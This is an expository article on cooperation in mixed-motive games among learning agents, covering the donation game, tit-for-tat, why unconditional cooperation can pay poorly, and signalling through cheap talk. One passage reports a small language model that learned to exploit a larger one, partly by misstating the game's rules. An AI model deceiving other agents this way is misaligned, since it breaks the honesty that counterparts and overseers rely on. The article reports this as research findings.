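# Choosing Whom to Cooperate With: Indiscriminate Cooperation, Partner Choice and Reputation among Learning Agents

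## What is a mixed-motive game, and what does it mean to cooperate with everyone?

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, when one driver wants to move into another's lane on a busy road, both want the traffic to keep flowing, but each would rather the other braked. Similarly, countries that share a fishery each benefit when the others limit their catch, but give up fish when they limit their own.

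An agent in a mixed-motive game, whether a person, a company or a computer program, can cooperate with every partner it meets, with none, or only with those it chooses. Biologists and economists have compared these policies for decades, and AI researchers now compare them in programs that learn. The comparison matters because, under some conditions, an agent that always cooperates ends up as badly off as one that never does.

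Mixed-motive games lie between games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi, whose players win or lose as a team, and games of pure conflict, such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least one pair a reason to team up.

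AI research had won much of its fame in games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. They proposed a field called cooperative AI, which would study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Others had made parts of the case before (Sarit Kraus urged the study of mixed-motive problems in 1997), but the 2020 paper became the field's founding agenda.

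The agenda distinguished cooperation from alignment, the problem of making a machine pursue what its owner wants. Solving alignment gives an owner and a machine purely common interests, but the owner's conflicts with other people remain, and the machine inherits them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which serves the user at the expense of other diners. Conflicts can also arise between agents within one organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents that represent different business units, have to compromise over a shared deadline, and may settle on a plan that suits none of them.

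### The donation game and its relatives

The simplest game for studying this is the donation game, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023), a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's payoff first and its partner's second.

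| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting gives the agent a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The agent gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. The partner can reason in the same way, and if both do, they each get 0 when they could have each had 2 by cooperating.

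Game theorists call that outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Such an outcome is stable, but it may still be bad for everyone. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) points out that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a donation game played once. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

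The outcome can be bad even when the players want almost the same thing. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent receives the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own half is the worse one, or 2 if the halves are equal. When both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Whenever both choose the same quality above 0, either agent gains by going one level lower. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent 2 and makes the service worthless.

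The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, and both are social dilemmas: mixed-motive games in which each player is tempted to defect although all do better if all cooperate. The four payoffs are usually written R (both cooperate), T (defecting against a cooperator), S (cooperating with a defector) and P (both defect), and here they are 2, 3, −1 and 0. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, set out the usual conditions. R must be larger than both P and S, and 2R must be larger than T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. Players must also have at least one of two reasons to defect: greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R), or fear, the loss avoided by defecting against a defector (P − S). In the donation game both equal 1, the payoff a player gives up by cooperating.

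Other social dilemmas mix greed and fear differently. In a stag hunt, each of two hunters chooses between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. A hunter is tempted to choose the hare only by fear that the other will, because a hunter who trusts the other to choose the stag gains nothing by switching.

In a public goods game, as *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* describes it, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. The pot is then multiplied by a number larger than one but smaller than the size of the group, and shared equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each coin paid in returns half a coin to the player who paid it, so a player always earns more by keeping the coin, whatever the others do. Players face the same temptation to give nothing in the donation game, but in a public goods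 game the benefit goes to the whole group. This matters for choosing partners because a contributor cannot withhold the benefit from a member who paid nothing.

### Cooperators, defectors and discriminators

An unconditional cooperator cooperates with every partner, whatever the partner does, which is the strict meaning of cooperating with everyone. An unconditional defector never cooperates. A discriminator cooperates with some partners and not others, depending on their behaviour, reputation or signals. The standard discriminator is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It became famous by doing well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

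After the first round, two probabilities describe each of these agents: p, the chance that it cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q, the chance that it cooperates after its partner defected. The unconditional cooperator has p = q = 1, and the unconditional defector has p = q = 0. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, while generous tit-for-tat, a more forgiving variant, has q somewhat above 0. The difference p − q is the agent's responsiveness, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both unconditional agents.

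A record of play may not show whether an agent cooperates unconditionally. Two tit-for-tat players who make no mistakes cooperate in every round, as two unconditional cooperators would. The difference shows only when somebody defects. To say that an agent cooperates with everyone is therefore to make a claim about how it would treat partners it may never have met, and a researcher who wants to establish that claim has to test the agent against a defector.

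### Playing once, playing again, and changing partners

In one-shot play, two agents meet once. Tit-for-tat has no advantage there, since it cooperates on its first move and the game then ends. In repeated play, the same two agents meet again and can react to each other's earlier moves. Over ten rounds against an unconditional defector, an unconditional cooperator loses 10 and the defector gains 30. Tit-for-tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. Two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each.

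Repetition also changes the equilibria. Suppose that after each round the pair meets again with probability w, so the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a partner that always cooperates expects 2/(1 − w) in total, while one that always defects gets 3 in the first round and 0 from then on. Cooperating gives a higher expected total when w is above 1/3, or in general above c/b. Mutual tit-for-tat is then a Nash equilibrium. But so is mutual unconditional defection, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld treat the large number of equilibria as a problem in its own right, because repetition makes cooperation possible but does not determine which equilibrium the players choose. Cooperation also requires that the players not both know which round is the last. If they do, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither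 has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Under random rematching, agents draw a new partner from a population each time. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* calculates the average payoffs when every agent is equally likely to meet every other. In a population of 100 in which half always cooperate and half always defect, a cooperator averages about 0.48 per game and a defector about 1.52. The gap is c + b/(N − 1), where N is the population size, or 1.03 here, regardless of the number of cooperators. It is slightly more than c because a cooperator cannot meet itself, and so has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector does. Tit-for-tat works poorly in such a population because a new partner's last move was towards somebody else. To discriminate, an agent needs either a memory of individuals and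 a fair chance of meeting them again, or information about how they treated others, which is their reputation.

### How a learning agent reaches a decision

The strategies above are fixed rules, but much of the AI research concerns agents that arrive at their own rules, in one of two quite different ways.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, describe one well-known method, Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After every move it corrects the estimate:

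new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. In one-shot donation games, there is no next situation, so the γ term drops out. Suppose a learner with α = 0.1 starts with both estimates at 0. If it cooperates with a cooperator and earns 2, its estimate for cooperating rises to 0.2. If half of its partners cooperate, its estimates will drift towards 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting. It mostly picks the action with the higher estimate and only occasionally tries the other, so it ends up defecting.

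To learn anything like tit-for-tat, the agent must give enough weight to future rewards. It must also observe its partner's last move, so that it can keep separate estimates for partners who cooperated and those who defected. An agent that observes nothing about its partners has to treat them all alike, however long it trains.

Another difficulty is that the partners are often learning too. As each agent improves, it changes the conditions under which the others learn, so an estimate that was accurate a thousand games ago may be wrong now. Du and colleagues list this among the basic problems of learning in groups. Outside payoff tables, agents also seldom have an explicit option to cooperate. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, had agents gather fruit and hunt in packs in small simulated worlds, and argued that in such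 settings cooperativeness is a property of a whole policy rather than of any single action.

A language-model agent uses a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The experimenter describes the rules, the payoffs and usually the moves so far, and asks for a decision. The model writes an answer, often after some reasoning, and ordinary software extracts the move. In the usual set-up, the model does not change between rounds, and its only information about a partner is in the text it receives. If that text includes the partner's history, the agent can discriminate between partners from the second round on, without any practice at the game.

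The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that changing how a game is described can alter what language models do, even when the game itself stays the same. It adds that the classic games probably appear in the models' training data. A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be reproducing what was written about prisoner's dilemmas in that data, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner in a negotiation that doesn't resemble a textbook game.

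### Three yardsticks

An agent's success can be measured by its own payoff or by the total payoff of the group. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish an individual perspective, which serves the goals of one participant, from a planner's perspective, which serves the population. In the donation game, each act of cooperation lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the group's total by 2, no matter who the recipient is. An unconditional cooperator that meets an unconditional defector therefore gets −1, but the pair's total is 2, compared with 0 for two defectors.

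Both of these measures hold the other agents' behaviour fixed. A third is the payoff after the others have adapted, whether by learning, by copying more successful agents, or because their owners have replaced them. Murase and colleagues model copying as a process in which an agent picks another at random, compares payoffs and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(σ × gap)), where the gap is its own payoff minus the other's and σ is the strength of selection. In the half-and-half population of 100, with σ = 1, the probability of switching is about 74% for a cooperator that compares itself with a defector and about 26% for a defector that compares itself with a cooperator. The average payoff starts at 1 per game and falls towards 0 as defectors multiply. The payoff of the remaining unconditional cooperators falls below 0, even though their behaviour has not changed.

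## Why can always cooperating pay as badly as never cooperating?

Neither an unconditional cooperator nor an unconditional defector changes its behaviour in response to its partner. The cooperator therefore cannot protect itself when many of its partners defect, and it gives them no reason to stop. In a population whose members copy whoever earns most, unconditional cooperators can also undo the cooperation that discriminators have built.

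### The agent's own payoff

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of the donation game with each of ten partners, again with b = 3 and c = 1. Of these partners, m always defect and the rest play tit-for-tat. No agent makes mistakes or changes strategy.

An unconditional cooperator earns 2 per round with a tit-for-tat partner and loses 1 per round to a defector. Over ten rounds with each of 10 − m tit-for-tat partners and m defectors, its total is 20(10 − m) − 10m = 200 − 30m. An unconditional defector gains 3 from each tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops cooperating. It gains nothing from other defectors, so its total is 3(10 − m) = 30 − 3m. A tit-for-tat player earns 20 with each tit-for-tat partner and loses 1 to each defector in the first round, so its total is 20(10 − m) − m = 200 − 21m.

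| Defectors among the ten partners (m) | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 30 | 200 |
| 3 | 110 | 21 | 137 |
| 6 | 20 | 12 | 74 |
| 7 | −10 | 9 | 53 |
| 9 | −70 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | −100 | 0 | −10 |

The unconditional cooperator earns slightly more than the unconditional defector when six of its ten partners defect, but less when seven do. If m is the number of partners who defect, the two totals are equal when 200 − 30m = 30 − 3m, at m ≈ 6.3. Tit-for-tat earns far more than both around that point, and the unconditional defector overtakes it only when all ten partners defect.

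The crossing point depends on the length of the game and the payoffs. In two-round games, an unconditional cooperator falls behind once more than a third of its partners defect, while in very long games it falls behind only once almost two thirds do. If b is 1.5 instead of 3, it falls behind in the ten-round game when about a quarter of its partners defect.

The result also depends on the other partners being discriminators. If they were unconditional cooperators instead, a defector would earn 30 points from each and a cooperator 20, so the cooperator would finish 100 points behind for every value of m. Over ten rounds, always cooperating earns 10 points less than always defecting with a partner that always cooperates or always defects. With a tit-for-tat partner, it earns 17 points more (20 instead of 3). So always cooperating beats always defecting only if more than 10/27 of the partners,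 about 37%, play tit-for-tat.

### What each strategy teaches its partners

So far the partners have been fixed. Now suppose a partner can adapt and faces an agent that reacts only to the partner's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Let δ be the probability that the pair plays another round.

If the partner cooperates now, it pays c. In return, the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round rises from q to p, and the agent's cooperation is worth b to the partner. The next round takes place with probability δ, so the partner's expected gain from cooperating is

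δb(p − q) − c.

The sum excludes later rounds because the agent's behaviour in them depends on what the partner does later, not on what the partner does now.

For tit-for-tat, p − q is 1, so with δ = 0.9 the partner gains 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 each time it cooperates. For both unconditional agents, p − q is 0, so the first term disappears and the partner loses c by cooperating. An agent does much better with a partner that always cooperates than with one that never does, but it receives that benefit whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate in return.

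A Q-learning partner's estimate for defecting would therefore settle 1 above its estimate for cooperating, whether the partner faces an agent that always cooperates or one that never does.

An agent can avoid this without being as strict as tit-for-tat. The partner does better by cooperating whenever p − q is greater than c/(δb), which is about 0.37 here, so the agent can forgive some defections.

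*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured p and q for 25 language models in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, a responsiveness of 0.88. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%, a responsiveness of 0.01. In the donation game with δ = 0.9, a partner would gain about 1.4 by cooperating with an agent like Claude Opus 4.6 and lose almost 1 by cooperating with an agent like GPT-5 Nano. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated slightly more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so it rewarded partners for defecting.

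None of the four behavioural types that Affonso distinguishes cooperates unconditionally. Even the models that cooperated most stopped cooperating when their opponents defected. These figures are averages over many opponents and several kinds of social dilemma, so they don't show how a model behaves towards any particular partner. But they suggest that a high overall rate of cooperation is a poor guide to whether an agent cooperates unconditionally.

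### Experiments that compare all three strategies

The incentive argument can be derived on paper, but it assumes that partners notice how an agent responds and adjust to it. Several experiments have tested this with learning agents.

The most direct test is by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They used a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five grid and pick up coins of two colours, one for each player. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained to maximise the pair's total reward learned to take only their own coins. Agents trained to maximise their own reward learned to take everything. The researchers then combined these two policies into a third agent. It cooperated until its partner had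 gained too much by taking coins of the agent's colour, defected for long enough to cancel the gain, and then cooperated again.

They played these agents against each other and measured how much a partner gained by always cooperating instead of always defecting. A partner of the unconditional cooperator scored 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. A partner of the unconditional defector scored −56 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Only the responsive agent made cooperation worthwhile, since its partner scored 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting.

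Based on the same scores, in a mixed group where half of an agent's partners defected and half were responsive, the unconditional cooperator would average 4.5 points per game, the defector 17 and the responsive agent 24.5. The cooperator would fall behind the defector once about 36% of its partners defected, a lower share than in the ten-round donation game.

In a second experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy and let an untrained, selfish learner practise against it. Learners paired with the unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. Those paired with the unconditional defector also learned to take every coin, though more slowly, because the defector reached most of the coins first. Those paired with the responsive agent learned to cooperate.

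The effect was weaker in the paper's other game, a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. The paper reports that a partner gained 2.5 by cooperating with the responsive agent, but in its full table of results, cooperating and defecting partners both score −4 against that agent, so the evidence from Coins is much stronger.

An agent can also be responsive without seeing its partner's moves. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) placed two agents on opposite sides of a lake, where neither could see what the other caught. A young fish was worth 1 point to the agent that caught it, but if left alone, it swam across and matured into a fish worth 3 points to the other agent. Leaving a young fish is much like cooperating in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The responsive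 agent watched only its own catch and stopped cooperating when the catch fell below what a cooperative partner would have allowed. In 22 match-ups, it kept cooperating with cooperators and soon avoided full exploitation by defectors. But judging by results takes time, and when the harm from defection was rare but large, defectors could exploit the agent in short games before it had enough evidence to react.

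Language models give similar results. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two agents divide hats, books and balls that each values differently. An unconditional cooperator bids high only for the items that it values more, and an unconditional defector bids the maximum for everything. A third agent was a language model that had learned to respond to its partner. Against the unconditional cooperator, a defector earned 141.7, where a second cooperator would have earned about 128. Against the unconditional defector, a defector earned 82.5 and a cooperator 68.3. In both cases, the partner earned about 14 points less by cooperating. Against the responsive agent, a cooperator earned 102.7 and a defector 86.5, so the partner earned about 16 points more by cooperating.

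| Partner's gain from always cooperating instead of always defecting | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a responsive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, ten rounds (calculated) | −10 | −10 | +17 |
| Coins (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | −41 | −58 | +33 |
| Dividing items (Piche and colleagues) | about −14 | −14 | +16 |

The last figure in the table, the cooperator's 102.7, is the least certain. It is an average over eight training runs with a standard deviation of 19.4, and the spread is partly due to two runs that produced a greedy agent instead of a responsive one. The responsive agents also took advantage of the unconditional cooperator, earning 134 to its 102.7, so even a partner that is willing to cooperate with its own kind may take more from an agent that always cooperates.

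Piche and colleagues also trained a small language model against a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, whose behaviour they held fixed. Before dividing a pile of coins, the two models exchanged messages about how much each valued them. After about 50 training steps, the small model had begun to exploit the large one, whose reward fell as the small model's rose. When they trained a similar model against a fixed responsive agent, it learned to cooperate. In the first experiment, the small model sometimes won by misstating the rules of the game, and GPT-OSS-120B believed it, so the large model's losses came partly from gullibility and not only from unconditional cooperation.

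A partner that reasons but misreads the agent may not respond to the incentive at all. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents with fixed strategies, without naming the strategies in the prompt. Against an unconditional cooperator, the model's probability of defecting rose from 60% in the first ten rounds to 98% in the last ten, as expected from the incentive argument. It also rose against tit-for-tat, from 55% to 73%, although the model should have learned to cooperate with that opponent.

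This happened because the model had often defected early, and tit-for-tat copied those defections. The model had access only to the record of recent rounds, which then looked like play against an unconditional defector, so it inferred that it was facing one and kept defecting. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one model, and a more capable one might recognise tit-for-tat sooner. But their result shows that responsiveness changes a partner's behaviour only if the partner can tell that its own choices make a difference.

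Responsiveness also does not reliably emerge when two selfish agents learn together. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 pairs of learners in a repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Each learner began with a random strategy and accepted small changes to it that raised its own payoff. Only about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Pairs that began with both players always defecting continued to defect, because neither could gain by changing alone. This changed when one learner's objective also included fairness and the pair's total payoff. That learner sometimes cooperated at a loss, and once it cooperated conditionally, its selfish partner could gain by cooperating too.

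### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

Unconditional cooperators can also cause trouble in a population that already cooperates. Suppose every member plays either tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation, and members sometimes copy others who earn more. In the ten-round game, everyone cooperates in every round and earns 20 with each partner. Since both strategies earn the same, copying favours neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators can rise or fall by chance.

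A defector that enters this population gains 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each unconditional cooperator. If s is the share of tit-for-tat players, the defector averages 3s + 30(1 − s) per partner. This is more than 20 when s is below about 37%, which means that unconditional cooperators make up more than about 63% of the population. The threshold is the same as in the ten-partner example because, in both cases, cooperating rather than defecting gains 17 with each partner that responds and loses 10 with each that does not.

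As defectors spread, unconditional cooperators decline first, because they lose 10 points to each defector they meet, while tit-for-tat players lose only 1. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, defectors have nobody left to exploit for more than one round. Tit-for-tat players then earn more than defectors as long as they make up at least 1/18 of the population (about 6%), because the 20 points they earn with each other outweigh their small losses to defectors. If enough tit-for-tat players survive, cooperation recovers, and unconditional cooperators can spread again.

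Theorists describe unconditional cooperators in this situation as second-order free riders. A first-order free rider benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines second-order free riders as players who do not bear the burden of punishing first-order free riders, and gives players that always cooperate as an example. Unconditional cooperators benefit when others discriminate, because discrimination keeps defectors rare, but they do not discriminate themselves.

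In the donation game, an agent keeps more by refusing to help than by helping, so an unconditional cooperator that meets a defector does worse than a discriminator would. It may therefore seem odd to call unconditional cooperation free-riding. The unconditional cooperator has an advantage only when defectors are scarce and discriminating has some other drawback. For example, a discriminator may have to remember what each partner did, or may gain a bad reputation among observers who do not know why it refused to help. Norms for judging refusals are meant to address this reputation problem.

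Mistakes also lower the payoffs of tit-for-tat players. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, each player averages only 1 per round instead of 2. Two unconditional cooperators would lose almost nothing. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives this as the reason unconditional cooperators easily invade a tit-for-tat population. When mistakes happen, unconditional cooperators do not have to rely on chance to spread.

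That work also calculates the chance that cooperation spreads from a single newcomer. In a population of 100 unconditional defectors, a single tit-for-tat newcomer's strategy has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage. Because newcomers keep arriving, one eventually succeeds.

Together, these steps form a cycle. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had found oscillations between cooperation and defection in simple models by the early 1990s. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied finite populations containing only the three strategies, in which members occasionally switched strategy at random. The populations moved from unconditional defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and then back to defection. Under some conditions, they spent almost all their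 time with tit-for-tat, even though unconditional defection was the only strategy that did strictly better against itself than any alternative did against it. So unconditional cooperators may end each period of cooperation, but these periods can be long.

Whether they are long depends on the model's assumptions. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, note that such models usually let any strategy mutate into any other with equal probability. When they tried other plausible patterns of mutation, populations cooperated less. Deducting a small amount from the payoffs of complicated strategies also matters, because it makes tit-for-tat slightly worse than unconditional cooperation when everyone cooperates. With this deduction, according to *In and out of equilibrium II* (2012), unconditional defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy,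 meaning that no rare newcomer can spread against it directly. Populations can still leave it indirectly, when a newcomer that does only slightly worse than defection spreads by chance and allows a cooperative strategy to spread after it, much as unconditional cooperators allow defectors to spread.

Similar cycles can appear without a population. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) modelled two players who repeatedly chose one of the three strategies for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each favoured the strategy that would have earned the highest payoff so far. With perfect memory and full knowledge of each other's habits, they settled on unconditional defection. When they gradually forgot old results and judged each other from small samples of play, they could cycle between cooperation and defection. For example, a player that has recently seen little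 defection has less reason to accept the small payoff penalty for using tit-for-tat, and this makes defection attractive to the other player.

### Where the argument weakens

The case against unconditional cooperation concerns the agent's own payoff and how others adapt. Always cooperating still gives the group the highest immediate payoff. In the ten-partner example with six defectors, the agent and its partners earn a combined 280 from the agent's games if it always cooperates, 172 if it plays tit-for-tat and 8 if it always defects.

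The problem with always cooperating is that it rewards defectors most. Each defector earns 30 from an agent that always cooperates but only 3 from one that plays tit-for-tat, while each tit-for-tat partner earns 20 either way. Anyone who copies the most successful partner will therefore copy a defector if the agent always cooperates and a cooperator if it plays tit-for-tat. If nobody can learn, copy or be replaced, this objection disappears, and an agent that aims to maximize the total payoff has good reason to cooperate with everyone.

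In a stag hunt, the incentive argument fails for a different reason. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. If an agent always hunts the stag, its partner does best by joining in, since 4 is more than 3, but if the agent always hunts the hare, its partner does best by hunting the hare too. Partners therefore learn to cooperate with an agent that always cooperates and to defect against one that never does, and always cooperating is a good way to build trust. The argument applies fully only where greed, and not just fear, gives players a reason to defect.

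It also weakens among agents that are related or alike. Suppose that an agent's partner is a copy of itself with probability r, and otherwise a random member of the population. An unconditional cooperator then receives help more often than a defector does, because its copies help it. Its average payoff per round exceeds the defector's by rb − c, which is positive here if r is above 1/3. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule and use it to explain why animals help their relatives. The expression rb − c is δb(p − q) − c with r in place of δ(p − q). Cooperation is worthwhile in both cases because agents that give more also receive more, whether their partners are strangers who respond to what they do or copies of themselves.

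Discriminating may not be worth the effort where defectors are rare. In the ten-partner example, tit-for-tat earns 9 points more than unconditional cooperation for each defector among the partners. With one defector, that is 9 points out of almost 180. If keeping track of past behaviour took 1 point per partner off an agent's score, it would lose 10 points to gain 9, and would do better to cooperate with everyone. But this holds only while something else keeps defectors rare, and nothing would keep them rare if every agent cooperated unconditionally.

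Finally, selfish learners sometimes learn to cooperate. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 learners playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas that averaged 10,000 rounds, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. After each repeated game, both players adjusted their strategies to raise their own payoffs. When learners kept the same partner throughout, the average payoff fell to just above 1. When they changed partners after every repeated game, the average fell at first but then rose to the maximum of 3 as everyone learned to cooperate.

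This shows that the outcome for selfish learners depends on whom they meet as well as on how they learn. It does not show that unconditional cooperators would do well, since the learners could react to their partners within each long game. Lerer and Peysakhovich make a related point that tit-for-tat can become established in an evolving population of defectors because its players sometimes meet each other and cooperate for a long time, whereas two learners in a fixed pair never meet anyone else.

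## Why does a signal sent to everyone stop meaning anything?

A discriminator often has to decide whether to cooperate before it has seen much of its partner's behaviour. An agent that wants partners to choose it can send them a signal, such as a promise, a badge or an expensive gift. The signal loses its meaning if defectors send it as often as cooperators do, because partners cannot then use it to tell the two apart. It also loses meaning if one agent sends it to every partner, because no partner then learns that the agent has chosen it in particular.

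### When every type of agent sends the signal

Suppose 30% of agents are cooperators, and an agent that accepts an offer of partnership gains 2 if the other agent is a cooperator and loses 1 if it is a defector, as in one round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If the other agent is a cooperator with probability p, the average gain from accepting is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. An agent that knows only the 30% figure should therefore refuse every offer.

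Now suppose that 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors send a signal. Among 100 agents, 27 of the 30 cooperators and 7 of the 70 defectors send it, so 27 of the 34 signallers are cooperators. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(cooperator | signal) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

Accepting a signaller's offer is now worth about 1.4 on average. An agent that doesn't signal has only about a 0.05 probability of being a cooperator.

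If everyone signals, the formula becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.30, which is what partners believed at the start, so they refuse every offer. The 27 cooperators whose offers they had been accepting lose their partnerships, as do the defectors.

A signal can be useful without being very accurate. If 90% of cooperators signal, partners should keep accepting signallers until about 77% of defectors signal too. But no single defector has a reason not to signal, because one more false signal barely changes what partners believe. Partners may still accept agents when the signal is uninformative. If 40% of agents were cooperators, partners would accept everyone, with or without the signal.

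### Why talk is often uninformative

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and nobody can check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that must assign an applicant, Sally, to a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while the firm thinks the two equally likely. If Sally enjoys only the job that suits her ability, she tells the truth and the firm believes her, because she too would be worse off in the wrong job.

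Suppose instead that the demanding job pays better, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. Applicants of both kinds then say their ability is high, so the firm ignores what they say. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, the firm gives everyone the undemanding job, because that is worth 1.5 to it on average and the demanding job only 0.5. An able applicant then gets 0 instead of the 2 she would have had in the demanding job.

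Cooperators and defectors both want partners to accept them. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of university notes on cheap talk, gives the general result that no equilibrium is informative if every type of sender wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions. If one message led to acceptance more often than another, every type would send it, and it would stop distinguishing them.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, even when the players want the same thing. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker might as well talk at random, and if the speaker talks at random, the listener is right to ignore the messages. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They think listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe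 it.

The main result of *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is that talk can be informative but vague when the two sides' interests only partly align. Suppose an agent's reliability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and its partner wants to entrust it with an amount of work equal to its reliability. The agent would like 0.1 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the amount entrusted and its ideal amount. If the partner believed exact reports, every agent would exaggerate by 0.1, so exact reports are not credible.

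The agent can, however, credibly report whether its reliability is below or above 0.3. The partner then entrusts it with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported range. An agent with a reliability of 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports the lower range because the only possible exaggeration is too large. In the version that Wolitzky works through, the bias is the extra amount that the agent wants, and N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1) × bias < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven ranges, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the report conveys nothing.

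A sender who always wants the same thing may still be believable about something else. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who always wants a sale. The seller cannot convince a buyer that both goods are excellent, but has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent might similarly be believable about which of two tasks it does better, even if its partner has no reason to believe that it will do either.

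Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true. A message about intentions must also be self-committing, meaning that a speaker who is believed has a reason to carry it out. In a single donation game, "I will cooperate" is neither, because a defector also wants its partner to believe it, and a player who expects its partner to cooperate still earns more by defecting.

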